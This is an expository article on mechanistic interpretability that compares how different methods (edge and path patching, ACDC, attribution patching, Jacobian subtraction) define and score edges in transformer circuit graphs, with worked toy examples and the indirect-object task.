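# Do edges in transformer circuit graphs mean the same thing under different definitions?

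## The residual stream and the graphs drawn from it

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a trained neural network does by analysing its internal computation. It now mainly studies transformers, the architecture behind almost all large language models. One standard result is a circuit, a graph whose nodes are parts of the model and whose edges show which parts influence which others during a particular behaviour. Researchers have drawn circuits for finishing a sentence with the right name, comparing years and repeating a phrase from earlier in a text.

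Researchers draw the edges in circuit graphs by several different rules. Some swap a signal inside the model and measure the change in the output, some compute a derivative, and others trace direct routes through a simplified copy of the model. Someone who finds an edge from one component to another in two graphs drawn by different rules needs to know whether it means the same thing in both. All of these rules start from how a transformer adds up the outputs of its components.

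### A running sum

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (the embedding) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block contains several parallel attention heads, each of which moves information from some token positions to others. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. The model turns the final vector into a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

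A block never overwrites the vector it receives. The model adds the block's output to that vector and passes on the sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. They treat it as a channel that does no computing, and it is the only channel the blocks have. Write $y_0$ for the embedding, $f_i$ for block $i$ and $y_i$ for its output. Then

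$$y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + \dots + y_{i-1}),$$

which is the equation from which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, build their graph. Block 20 receives the output of block 3 as one term of a sum, whatever blocks 4 to 19 have done in the meantime. This is why circuit graphs have links between layers that are far apart. The output of an attention block is itself the sum of its heads' outputs, so each head can count as a term of its own.

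A signal can still disappear before it reaches the receiver. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons erase earlier contributions by adding their negative. In a graph, an erased signal would appear as two links of opposite sign into the same receiver, and either link alone would look important.

Each block applies one matrix when it reads from the stream and another when it writes to it. Multiplying one block's write matrix by a later block's read matrix gives a fixed linear connection between the two, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) explains that this linearity covers only the stream between the write and the read, while the nonlinear steps of attention and the MLP happen inside the blocks.

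Most transformers rescale the stream before a block reads it (layer normalisation), by a factor that depends on the whole sum. Elhage and colleagues fold most of this step into the neighbouring matrices and set the varying factor aside. This is harmless while the input stays fixed, but when an experimenter changes one sender's output, the factor can change too, which changes how much the receiver reads from every other sender.

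### Three graphs of one network

Take a transformer with two layers and, to keep the algebra short, treat each layer as a single block, $f$ and then $g$. Leave out the final conversion to logits. With $x$ as the embedding, the ordinary residual form is

$$a = x + f(x), \qquad \text{output} = a + g(a).$$

The graph is a single line with two blocks hanging off it, and everything after $f$ reads the same state $a$. Substituting for $a$ gives the factorized form:

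$$\text{output} = x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)).$$

Every block now has its own link from each earlier term. There are six: from $x$ to $f$, to $g$ and to the output, from $f$ to $g$ and to the output, and from $g$ to the output. The third form comes from Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, who use a network of just this shape as their running example. They "treeify" the graph by copying every shared part until each route from input to output has a private copy of the input:

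$$\text{output} = x_1 + f(x_2) + g(x_3 + f(x_4)).$$

The block $f$ now occurs twice, and the four copies of $x$ stand for the four routes. One route goes straight to the output, one goes through $f$ only, one through $g$ only, and one through $f$ and then $g$.

The three forms give identical outputs when all four copies hold the same value, but they differ in what an experimenter can change separately. In the residual form, a change to $f$'s output reaches everything downstream. In the factorized form, the experimenter can change what $g$ receives from $f$ while the output still receives the original. In a deeper network, many routes share the link from $f$ to $g$, and in the treeified form the experimenter can change each route separately.

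The contributions of the four routes can't simply be added to give the output, because $g$ acts on the sum $x_3 + f(x_4)$, and a nonlinear $g$ does not split into one term for $x_3$ and another for $f(x_4)$. Elhage and colleagues wrote the output as a sum over routes, but only for models without MLPs, and they treated the attention patterns (the weights that set how much each position draws on each other position) as given factors in every term.

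The finer forms grow quickly with depth. For $n$ blocks in a row, the factorized graph has $(n+1)(n+2)/2$ links. The number of routes is $2^n$, since each route either enters or skips each block. Two full layers, each with an attention block and an MLP, make four blocks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) counts 1+2+3+4+5 = 15 links for them, compared with 16 routes.

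The same count for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model with 12 heads per layer, depends heavily on the units one picks. Each head has three inputs. The query and key together determine which positions the head reads from, and the value determines what information it moves from them. Some researchers draw the three inputs as separate receivers.

| Units drawn in GPT-2 small | Links in the factorized graph | Routes from input to output |
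|---|---|---|
| Whole attention blocks and MLPs | 325 | about 17 million |
| Single heads and MLPs | 11,611 | about 10¹⁷ |
| Heads with separate query, key and value inputs, and MLPs | 32,491 | about 3 × 10²² |

These figures ignore token positions, which would multiply them again. The last row matches the roughly 32,000 links that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report for the model. Bhaskar and colleagues report 3.88 million links for CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times larger. Nobody can test 10²² routes one at a time, so Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, leave treeified experiments out of their study.

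### Nodes, edges and circuits

A node is any unit that a researcher draws as a point in the graph, such as a head, an MLP, a learned feature or a state of the residual stream. An edge represents the influence of a sender node on a receiver node, scored by a stated rule. Conmy and colleagues observe that edges must be faithful to the model's computation, but that this requirement does not settle how to define them. The choice of edges also determines which influences count as direct.

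In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used only attention heads as nodes, so they counted a signal from one head to another as direct even if it passed through an MLP on the way. Conmy and colleagues studied the same model but gave the MLPs their own nodes, so the same signal is indirect and runs along two edges. Neither graph is wrong about the network, but an edge between two heads covers more in the first graph because it includes paths through MLPs.

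A complete definition of an edge must specify which nodes exist, which routes count as direct, what the experimenter holds fixed, and the units of the score. Here, "edge convention" means all four choices together.

A circuit is a subset of nodes and edges that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) defines it strictly as a set of edges, each an additive contribution sent through the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, instead pick a set of nodes, which inherits its edges from the full graph. The scoring rules in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) treat a node as equivalent to all its outgoing edges. Under either node-based approach, a circuit can include an edge between two important heads even if nothing important passes along it.

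Heads and MLPs are coarse units, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers train extra networks to get finer nodes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input through a few active features, and in the cross-layer version each feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) points out that an edge between transcoder features is one feature's direct influence on another for a particular input. An edge score that compares a normal prompt with an altered one measures a different quantity.

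### The indirect object task

Many comparisons of circuits use indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 prompts, the model's mean logit difference was 3.56, and it gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

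Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the logits, so a difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 between the names. The right name still received 49% of the probability on average, and most of the rest went to words other than the two names. The logit difference doesn't measure the probability on those other words, and it doesn't change when both names' logits rise equally.

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that a name has already occurred. Others, the S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, here John), use this signal to steer later heads away from the repeated name. Those later heads, the name movers, copy the other name to the output.

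### Ablation and faithfulness

Researchers test such a claim by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking whether the behaviour survives. Ablating an activation means replacing it with a value that lacks the relevant information, which can be zero, a mean over many prompts, or the activation's value on another prompt (resampling). Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later blocks rely on the average value of an earlier output as a constant offset. They instead used means over prompts with the same templates but three unrelated names. This kind of mean keeps the information that a head is sending a name but removes the information about which name it is.

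The choice of ablation changes the task as well as the noise level. Miller and colleagues note that zero ablation suits someone who wants the circuit to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next. With mean ablation, that mechanism can drop out of the circuit, leaving only the mechanism for selecting which name.

Faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that survives. Let $m$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the full model and $C$ the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. The IOI work used

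$$\frac{m(C)}{m(M)} \times 100\%,$$

and its circuit recovered 87%, or roughly 3.1 of the 3.56. A later version, which *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) sets out, puts the zero point at the empty circuit $\varnothing$, with every component ablated:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

If ablating the whole model left a difference of 0.5, the same circuit would score 85% on this scale. Both scores can exceed 100%, because GPT-2 small contains heads that make the correct name less likely, and a circuit that omits them can outperform the full model.

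For that reason, the benchmark *MIB* (2025) uses two scores, both computed over circuits of many sizes. The area under the faithfulness curve rewards finding components that help. The area between the curve and 1 rewards matching the model, including its harmful components. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average the absolute error over individual prompts, so that an overshoot on one prompt doesn't cancel a shortfall on another.

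Each of these scores measures a circuit as a whole. Two quite different sets of edges can both reach 90% faithfulness, so high faithfulness under two edge conventions does not show that the conventions agree.

### Three tests of agreement

The strictest test is whether two conventions give the same edge the same score. This requires the conventions to use the same set of nodes and the same units, and often they share neither. For example, one score may be a change in logit difference and another a contribution to a single feature's activation. Where the scores can be converted and are equal, the conventions agree, because applying the same cutoff to both sets of scores gives the same graph.

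A weaker requirement is that both conventions select the same edges. Scores in different units can meet it if they rank the edges in the same order. A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of items in both selections divided by the number in at least one. The overlap can be low even for nodes. Li and Subramani applied two automated scoring methods to the same models and tasks, and the resulting sets of heads and MLPs had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23.

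The weakest requirement is that the two graphs support the same account of the mechanism. Two IOI graphs might share few edges and still both show heads that detect the repeated name acting on heads that copy the other name. A vague enough account would be compatible with almost any set of edges, so this test is useful only if some set of edges could contradict the account. The IOI work provides such an account, in which the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers through the name movers' queries. A graph in which they acted through the values instead would be evidence for a different mechanism, however many heads the two graphs shared.

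## Edges defined by replacing activations

The most direct way to test whether one component influences another is to change the signal between them and measure the effect on the output. Researchers usually take the replacement signal from a second prompt that resembles the original but calls for a different answer. Procedures differ in how they confine the change to one link, and they can give the same pair of heads very different scores.

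### Edge patching

Ordinary activation patching overwrites a component's whole output, so every later component that reads it receives the new value. Edge patching changes what one receiver reads from one sender and leaves the sender's other readers alone. *How To Do Patching Fast*, the post that introduced the term, describes an efficient procedure:

1. Run the model on the second prompt and store the sender's output, $z'_u$.
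2. Run the model on the original prompt. At the receiver $v$, add the difference $z'_u - z_u$ to the input, where $z_u$ is the sender's output in the current run.
3. Let everything after the receiver run as normal, and record the change in the logit difference or another measure.

This works because the receiver's input is a sum that includes the sender's output, so adding the difference is the same as replacing that term. In GPT-2, each block normalises its own copy of the stream after the addition, so the receiver's rescaling factor adjusts to the new sum. The shortcut would fail in a model that normalised the stream itself between layers.

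The same method can patch many edges in one run. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the input to $v$ as

$$\sum_{u} \big[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\big],$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 for an edge that the experimenter leaves alone and 0 for one that they patch. Patches further upstream may already have altered $z_u$, which is why the second step subtracts the current value and not a stored one.

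A toy network makes the scores easy to compare. Head A outputs 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the second. An MLP, M, follows A and outputs twice what it receives from A. A later head, B, outputs three times the sum of A and M. The embedding contributes nothing and there is no normalisation, so the final output on the original prompt is A + M + B = 1 + 2 + 9 = 12.

Patching the edge from A to B gives B an input of 0 + 2 instead of 1 + 2. B then outputs 6 instead of 9, so the edge scores −3. The edge from A directly to the output scores −1. The edge from A to M scores −8, because M falls from 2 to 0, which lowers the output by 2 directly and by another 6 through B.

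If the experimenter patches all three edges at once, every reader of A receives 0, as if A had output 0. In any network, a component affects the rest of the model only through its readers, so patching all of its outgoing edges has the same effect as patching the node.

The edge scores add up to the node's score here (−3 − 1 − 8 = −12) because the toy network is linear, but in other networks they need not. Suppose a sender feeds two receivers, and a later block responds whenever at least one of them is active. Patching only one of the two edges changes nothing, while patching the sender removes the response. A sender can therefore have a large effect even if each of its outgoing edges scores zero.

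### Path patching in the IOI work

Wang and colleagues used a related intervention, which they called path patching, to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the logits. It takes four forward passes:

- **Pass A** runs the model on the new prompt, which has three unrelated names, and stores every activation.
- **Pass B** does the same for the original prompt.
- **Pass C** runs the original prompt with the sender head set to its value from pass A and every other head frozen at its value from pass B. The model recomputes the MLPs and layer norms. The experimenter saves the value that the receiver would now take.
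- **Pass D** runs the original prompt again with only the receiver overwritten by the saved value. Everything after the receiver responds normally.

The score is the change in logit difference from the unpatched model to pass D. Wang and colleagues averaged it over more than 200 pairs of prompts. A receiver can be the query, key or value of one or more heads, or the final state of the residual stream. When the receiver was the final state, patching the name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, counting from zero), sharply lowered the logit difference. When the receivers were the name movers' queries, patching four heads in layers 7 and 8 had especially large effects, and these were named the S-inhibition heads.

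Freezing the other heads in pass C blocks every route through those heads, but not those through MLPs. The sender's new output changes the output of each MLP on the way, and those changes feed into later MLPs and the receiver. An edge between two heads therefore covers the direct link and every chain of MLPs between them. Two MLPs lie between head 7.3 and head 9.9, which makes four routes, and three lie between head 9.9 and the final state, which makes eight.

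Wang and colleagues chose this because they wanted to explain the task in terms of attention heads. They found that GPT-2 small could still do the task after they knocked out any single MLP except the first, but not after they knocked out all the later MLPs together. So the MLPs matter as a group, and the score of a head-to-head edge doesn't show how much of the effect went through them.

Edge patching on a graph with MLP nodes separates a node's direct contribution from its contribution through MLPs. In the toy network, the IOI procedure sets A to 0 and lets M drop to 0 as well, so B receives nothing and the edge from A to B scores −9. Edge patching gave the same edge a score of −3.

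| Intervention in the toy network | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Edge patching, A to output | −1 |
| Edge patching, A to M | −8 |
| Edge patching, A to B | −3 |
| IOI path patching, A to output | −3 |
| IOI path patching, A to B | −9 |
| Node patching, A | −12 |

The IOI scores also add up to −12, but the −8 that edge patching assigns to the edge into M is split between the edge from A to B (−6) and the edge from A to the output (−2).

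Papers that use "path patching" differ in how they treat MLPs. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, kept the IOI convention for the larger GPT-2 Medium, patching only paths between heads and letting the model recompute the MLPs. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) applies path patching to the comparison of years but includes MLPs as explicit steps in the paths. One of its tests patches two paths together from the layer 10 attention block to the logits, one through MLP 10 and the other through MLPs 10 and 11. According to *APP* (2025), path patching remains one of the most widely used techniques for finding circuits, so anyone comparing two published graphs of heads needs to check how the MLPs were treated in each.

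### Patching whole routes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised path patching to any set of routes from input to output, using the treeified form of the network. In the two-block example, an experimenter can change only the route through $f$ and then $g$ by giving the second prompt to that route's copy of the input and leaving the other three copies unchanged. In the toy network, the four routes from A have scores of −1 (straight to the output), −2 (through M), −3 (through B) and −6 (through M and then B).

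Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues mostly ran the test in reverse. They listed the routes that were important under a hypothesis, fed the second prompt to all the others, and checked whether the output stayed the same. One behavior they studied was induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts "B" after a later "A". In the standard account, an early head marks each token with the token before it, and a later induction head uses these marks, through its keys, to find the token that followed the earlier "A". The induction head's queries and values come directly from the token embeddings.

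They tested this account in a two-layer model without MLPs. On their scale, 100% means that the loss stays the same on every example, and 0% means that the hypothesis does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant. The routes in the standard account scored only 28.2%. Adding routes through other first-layer heads, which carried information about the current token and several recent ones, raised the score to 73.5%. The few direct edges in the standard account had therefore left out much of the information that the induction heads use.

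Edge patching can reproduce some of these experiments with much less computation. In a model with two attention layers and an MLP between them, an experimenter may want to change only the route from head 0.0 through the MLP to head 1.0. Patching only the edge from head 0.0 to the MLP would also affect head 1.1, which receives the MLP's new output too. *How To Do Patching Fast* solves this by running the model on the second prompt and patching original values into every edge off the route.

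Now suppose that the experimenter wants to change two routes together:

- head 0.0 → MLP → head 1.0
- head 0.1 → MLP → head 1.1

Head 1.0 should receive the MLP's output with only head 0.0 changed, and head 1.1 should receive it with only head 0.1 changed, but the MLP produces only one output in each run. If the experimenter patches both edges into the MLP, its output reflects both changes and goes to both later heads, which also opens the routes from 0.0 to 1.1 and from 0.1 to 1.0. Patching edges out of the MLP doesn't help, since the only other values available are its outputs on the two unaltered prompts. No set of edge patches can give both heads the right input, but the treeified network can because it contains a separate copy of the MLP for each route.

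In this example, a circuit graph that contains all four edges also contains the two unwanted routes. A claim about which routes matter can therefore be stronger than any claim a circuit graph can express about which edges matter.

### ACDC's search

One way to find a circuit is to score each edge separately in the full model. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), introduced by Conmy and colleagues, instead removes edges one after another and keeps each removal in place while it tests the next.

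The search starts with the full graph and works from the output back to the input. At each receiver it takes the incoming edges in turn and patches each one with its value from the second prompt. It then measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let $G$ be the full model, $H$ the graph so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ the graph without the edge in question. ACDC drops the edge for good if

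$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the experimenter chooses. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the search kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

ACDC uses ordinary edge patching, but an edge's score depends on which edges ACDC has already dropped. If two edges can stand in for each other, both score zero when patched separately in the full model. ACDC drops whichever it tests first and keeps the other, which has become essential, so the testing order decides which edge appears in the graph. Conmy and colleagues treat this order as a setting of the algorithm, and it changed the results in one of their tasks.

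The replacement values and the choice of measure mattered more. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when activations were replaced with values from a second prompt, but recovered the circuits perfectly when they were replaced with zeros. On IOI, ACDC missed the heads that lower the right name's logit when Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference as the measure, and found them only at very small thresholds when they used the KL divergence.

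### Estimating the effect with a gradient

Testing tens of thousands of edges one at a time is slow even for GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores from two forward passes and one backward pass. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replace the real intervention with a linear approximation:

$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_{v} L.$$

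Here $L$ is the measure, such as the logit difference, and $\nabla_v L$ is its gradient with respect to the receiver's input, evaluated on the original prompt. The first factor depends only on the sender and the second only on the receiver, so once the passes are complete, each edge requires one dot product.

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but swapping in another prompt's activation can be a large one. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with real edge patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak ($R^2$ = 0.27), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, so EAP's estimates were roughly twice the real effects. Several of the worst errors were on edges that start at the embeddings. EAP still recovered the hand-found circuits for IOI and greater-than better than ACDC did, which can't be due to accurate estimates of individual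 edges.

EAP can also miss an edge completely. Suppose a receiver outputs its input, capped at 1, and patching would lower that input from 2 to 0. The output would fall by 1, but the gradient at an input of 2 is zero, so EAP scores the edge at 0. KL divergence, used as the metric, causes the same problem for every edge, because it is at its minimum of zero when the model is unpatched, so all its gradients are zero.

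Hanna and colleagues addressed this with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over a series of blends between the two inputs. Their version, EAP-IG, scores an edge as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the token embeddings of the original and second prompts. With $m = 1$ this is plain EAP, and Hanna and colleagues used $m = 5$. If the blends move the receiver's input evenly in the ceiling example, the five gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.4, so the score is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8, much closer to the true −1.

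EAP-IG would still differ from edge patching with more steps, because blending the embeddings changes every activation in the model together, while edge patching changes one input of one receiver and keeps the rest. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG scores correlated with real patching scores at above 0.8 on all six of their tasks in GPT-2 small, and that EAP scores always correlated less well. But the two methods had errors of similar size, and over all edges EAP-IG reproduced the ranking from real patching less well than EAP did. EAP-IG matched that ranking better mainly among the top 50 or so edges, which are the ones a small circuit contains.

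EAP-IG is still in regular use. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) applies it to a graph of whole attention blocks and MLPs. Li and Subramani use it alongside relevance patching, which keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from layer to layer.

### Whose input the gradient belongs to

The formula for EAP depends on taking the gradient at the receiver's own input. It is easy to take it at the residual stream just before the receiver's layer instead, since the two vectors hold the same numbers during an ordinary run. The gradients differ because the stream has other readers. Call the stream's state at that point $r$. By the chain rule,

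$$\nabla_r L = \nabla_v L + \sum_{w \neq v} \nabla_w L,$$

where $w$ runs over everything else that reads $r$: the other heads in the layer, all later blocks and, through the skip connection, the output.

In the toy network, the gradient at B's own input is 3, so the edge from A to B scores −3, as it did under edge patching. The gradient at the stream just before B is 4, because a change there also goes straight to the output. Using that gradient gives a score of −4, which is the effect of changing A for everything that reads the stream from that point on. In a full transformer, this score would be the same for every head in B's layer, so it could not show which heads used the signal. Using the gradient at A's output gives −12, the score of the whole node.

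The same rule means that a sender's outgoing EAP scores always add up to its node score, even in a nonlinear network. Scores from real edge patching don't always do so. The EAP scores must be signed for this sum to hold, but *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores each component by adding the absolute scores of the edges that touch it. With this method, a sender with two outgoing edges worth +3 and −3 gets 6 from them, although a small change to its output would have no net effect.

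### Routes after the receiver

Edge patching and its gradient estimates all isolate the step from sender to receiver. None of them isolates what happens afterwards. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, make this explicit in their definition of an edge's exact effect. They hold every component between sender and receiver at its original value, compute the receiver's new value, and then let the rest of the model run:

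$$I(u \to v) = L\big(\text{model with } v \leftarrow v^{\text{direct}}\big) - L\big(\text{unpatched model}\big),$$

where $v^{\text{direct}}$ is the value that the receiver takes when only its direct input from the sender changes. The IOI procedure has the same last step, although its middle step lets the MLPs respond. The score is therefore in units of the final measure, and it includes every route from the receiver to the output.

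This makes an edge's score depend on parts of the network outside the edge. In the toy network, the edge from A to M scored −8, and −6 of that came through B. Without B, the same edge would score −2, even though M would still double whatever it received from A.

Effects after the receiver can also cancel. Suppose B outputs minus the sum of A and M instead of three times the sum. Patching the edge from A to M now lowers the output by 2 directly and raises it by 2 through B, so the edge scores zero. The cancellation is visible in the edges out of M, which score −2 for the edge to the output and +2 for the edge to B. Kramár and colleagues designed a correction for such cancellations in node scores, which repeats the backward pass with one layer's contribution removed each time. They left it out of their recommended method for edges because the receiver's outgoing edges already show the cancellation.

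A zero score from edge patching can thus mean that the sender doesn't affect the receiver, or that it changes the receiver strongly but the effects of that change cancel later. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the change in the receiver itself, as Jacobian subtraction does.

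## Edges defined by derivatives and by direct paths

A derivative can measure how much a sender changes a receiver without involving the rest of the model. Graphs with edges scored this way usually have learned features as nodes, and researchers often take features from the residual stream as well as from the attention and MLP outputs. When they include the residual stream, they need a rule for the skip connection, which carries the stream past each block unchanged.

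### Residual states as nodes

The state of the residual stream just before a layer affects the state just after it through the skip connection, the attention block and the MLP. The derivative of the later state with respect to the earlier one covers all these routes together. If a graph has nodes for the attention and MLP outputs, and the edge between the two states carries the whole derivative, the graph includes the routes through those nodes twice.

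Residual nodes also change how far an edge can reach. In a graph of whole heads and MLPs, the MLP in layer 2 has a direct edge to the MLP in layer 9. If the state before each layer is a node, the same influence has to pass through seven states, which takes eight edges.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built graphs of this kind for Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual state of every layer, and treated each feature at each token position as a node. Every activation also has an error node for the part that its SAE features miss, which was 1–15% of the variance. In one set of tasks, the model has to match a verb to its subject. A typical pair of prompts is "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the measure $L$ is the difference in log probability between "are" and "is".

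Their scoring rule has two cases. Some edges join a residual state to an attention or MLP output in the same layer, or join one of those outputs to the next residual state. These edges score

$$\nabla_v L \;\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\,(u' - u),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the activations of the sender and receiver on the original prompt, and $u'$ is the sender's activation on the second prompt. Read from right to left, the formula takes the change in the sender, converts it into a change in the receiver, and converts that into a change in $L$.

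The other case is an edge from one residual state to the next. Here Marks and colleagues subtract the routes through every node $w$ in between:

$$\nabla_v L \left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial u} - \sum_w \frac{\partial v}{\partial w}\,\frac{\partial w}{\partial u}\right)(u' - u).$$

This is called Jacobian subtraction, after the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. The expression in brackets describes the change in the receiver itself, and a researcher can compute it separately from the gradient of $L$.

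The sum over $w$ has to include the error nodes. Without them, whatever the SAEs did not reconstruct in the attention and MLP outputs would stay in the bracket and be counted as part of the skip connection.

### A route removed twice

The skip connection copies the stream, so a correct subtraction should leave the identity matrix, written here as 1. The actual result depends on how the model's blocks are arranged. Let $r$ be the state before the layer and $r'$ the state after it, and let $A$ and $M$ be the Jacobians of the attention block and the MLP, each with respect to its own input.

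In some models the attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, and both read $r$. The whole derivative of $r'$ with respect to $r$ is then $1 + A + M$. The path through the attention output contributes $A$ and the one through the MLP output contributes $M$, so subtracting both leaves 1.

In GPT-2 and many other models the blocks run in sequence, so the MLP reads $r$ plus the attention output. The whole derivative is

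$$(1 + M)(1 + A) = 1 + A + M + MA,$$

where $MA$ is the route through attention and then the MLP. Now apply the formula with total derivatives, which include every route between two nodes:

- The attention output affects $r'$ directly and through the MLP, so its term is $(1 + M)A = A + MA$.
- The MLP output responds to $r$ directly and through attention, so its term is $M(1 + A) = M + MA$.

Subtracting both terms leaves $1 - MA$, because the route through both blocks passes two intermediate nodes and the formula subtracts it once for each. More generally, a route through $k$ intermediate nodes ends up with a weight of $1 - k$. The direct route has the correct weight of 1, and routes through one node cancel, as they should, but longer routes remain with negative weight.

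The error can be large. If $A$ and $M$ are the numbers 2 and 0.5, then $MA = 1$ and the skip edge scores zero, although the skip connection passes on the whole signal. The formula can also create edges between token positions. A skip connection never moves anything between positions, but attention does, so $-MA$ can link residual states at two positions that have no direct connection.

Adding up the paths would not reveal the mistake. The two-edge path through the attention output carries $A + MA$, the path through the MLP output carries $M + MA$, and the skip edge carries $1 - MA$. These add up to the correct whole derivative, but it is divided wrongly among the edges.

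One way to correct the formula is to make $\partial v/\partial w$ a direct derivative, which holds the other intermediate nodes constant, and keep $\partial w/\partial u$ total. The formula then removes each indirect route once, in the term for the last intermediate node on that route. If both factors are direct derivatives, the formula does not remove the route through both blocks.

| Rule for the edge between residual states | Left over, blocks in parallel | Left over, blocks in sequence |
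|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, both derivatives total | $1$ | $1 - MA$ |
| Subtraction, direct derivative for the last step only | $1$ | $1$ |
| Subtraction, both derivatives direct | $1$ | $1 + MA$ |
| All intermediate nodes held constant | $1$ | $1$ |

In the 2024 version, Marks and colleagues apply stop-gradients, which make a backward pass treat a value as constant, only to the SAE errors. Without them, every feature's gradient would be zero, because any change in the features would produce an opposite change in the error. A further adjustment restores the exact gradients for everything upstream. The derivatives in the formula are therefore total, and nothing in the procedure prevents double counting.

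The problem doesn't affect the published Pythia graphs. According to a footnote in the same version, Pythia's attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, so no route within a layer passes through both. The formula is therefore right for Pythia but needs a correction for GPT-2.

### Holding the intermediate nodes constant

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, as it appeared at the ICLR conference, dropped both the two cases and the subtraction. This version gives one definition for every edge. Set the sender to its value on the second prompt, hold every intermediate node at its original value, and let the receiver respond. In the linear approximation, stop-gradients on all the intermediate nodes do the same job:

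$$\nabla_v L \;\left.\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\right|_{w\ \text{constant}} (u' - u).$$

With the attention and MLP outputs held constant, $r'$ is $r$ plus a constant, so the derivative is 1 in either layout. Gemma 2 models run attention before the MLP, so for Gemma-2-2B, the second model in the conference version, the old formula would have left $1 - MA$ instead of 1.

The new definition also changes edges that required no subtraction. In a sequential model, the old rule scored the edge from a residual state to the MLP output as $M(1 + A)$, which includes the route through attention. The new rule scores it as $M$ and makes the link from the attention output to the MLP output a separate edge. The new rule uses the same intervention that Kramár and colleagues used to define an edge's exact effect, but applies it to learned features and estimates the effect with a gradient. Jacobian subtraction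 and edge patching therefore define direct effects the same way when the subtraction is done correctly and the nodes are the same.

Faithfulness scores could not have shown the difference between the two versions. Marks and colleagues tested their circuits by ablating every node outside the circuit while keeping all connections between the remaining nodes. In the conference version, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject–verb agreement, and about 500 did so for Gemma-2-2B. These results support the choice of nodes but would be the same whichever rule scored the edges.

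Each SAE feature has a decoder vector, which it writes when active, and an encoder vector, which it uses to read the activation. A correct skip edge between two single features is the derivative of the receiving feature with respect to a feature in the previous residual state. If the receiving feature is active, this derivative is the dot product of the sender's decoder vector and the receiver's encoder vector. The product includes none of the transformer's own weights, so a strong skip edge shows that two SAEs represent the same direction in the stream, but gives no evidence about computation in the layer between them.

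### Separate scores for the skip connection

Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, derived the same product without any subtraction. They placed SAEs before and after an MLP block and its skip connection, and computed the Jacobian from the first set of features to the second as two separate terms:

$$W_{\text{enc}}\,W_{\text{dec}} \;+\; W_{\text{enc}}\,M\,W_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds the decoder vectors of the active features before the block, $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds the encoder vectors of the active features after it, and $M$ now includes the normalisation step. The first term is the skip path and the second is the MLP path. No route belongs to both, so none is counted twice.

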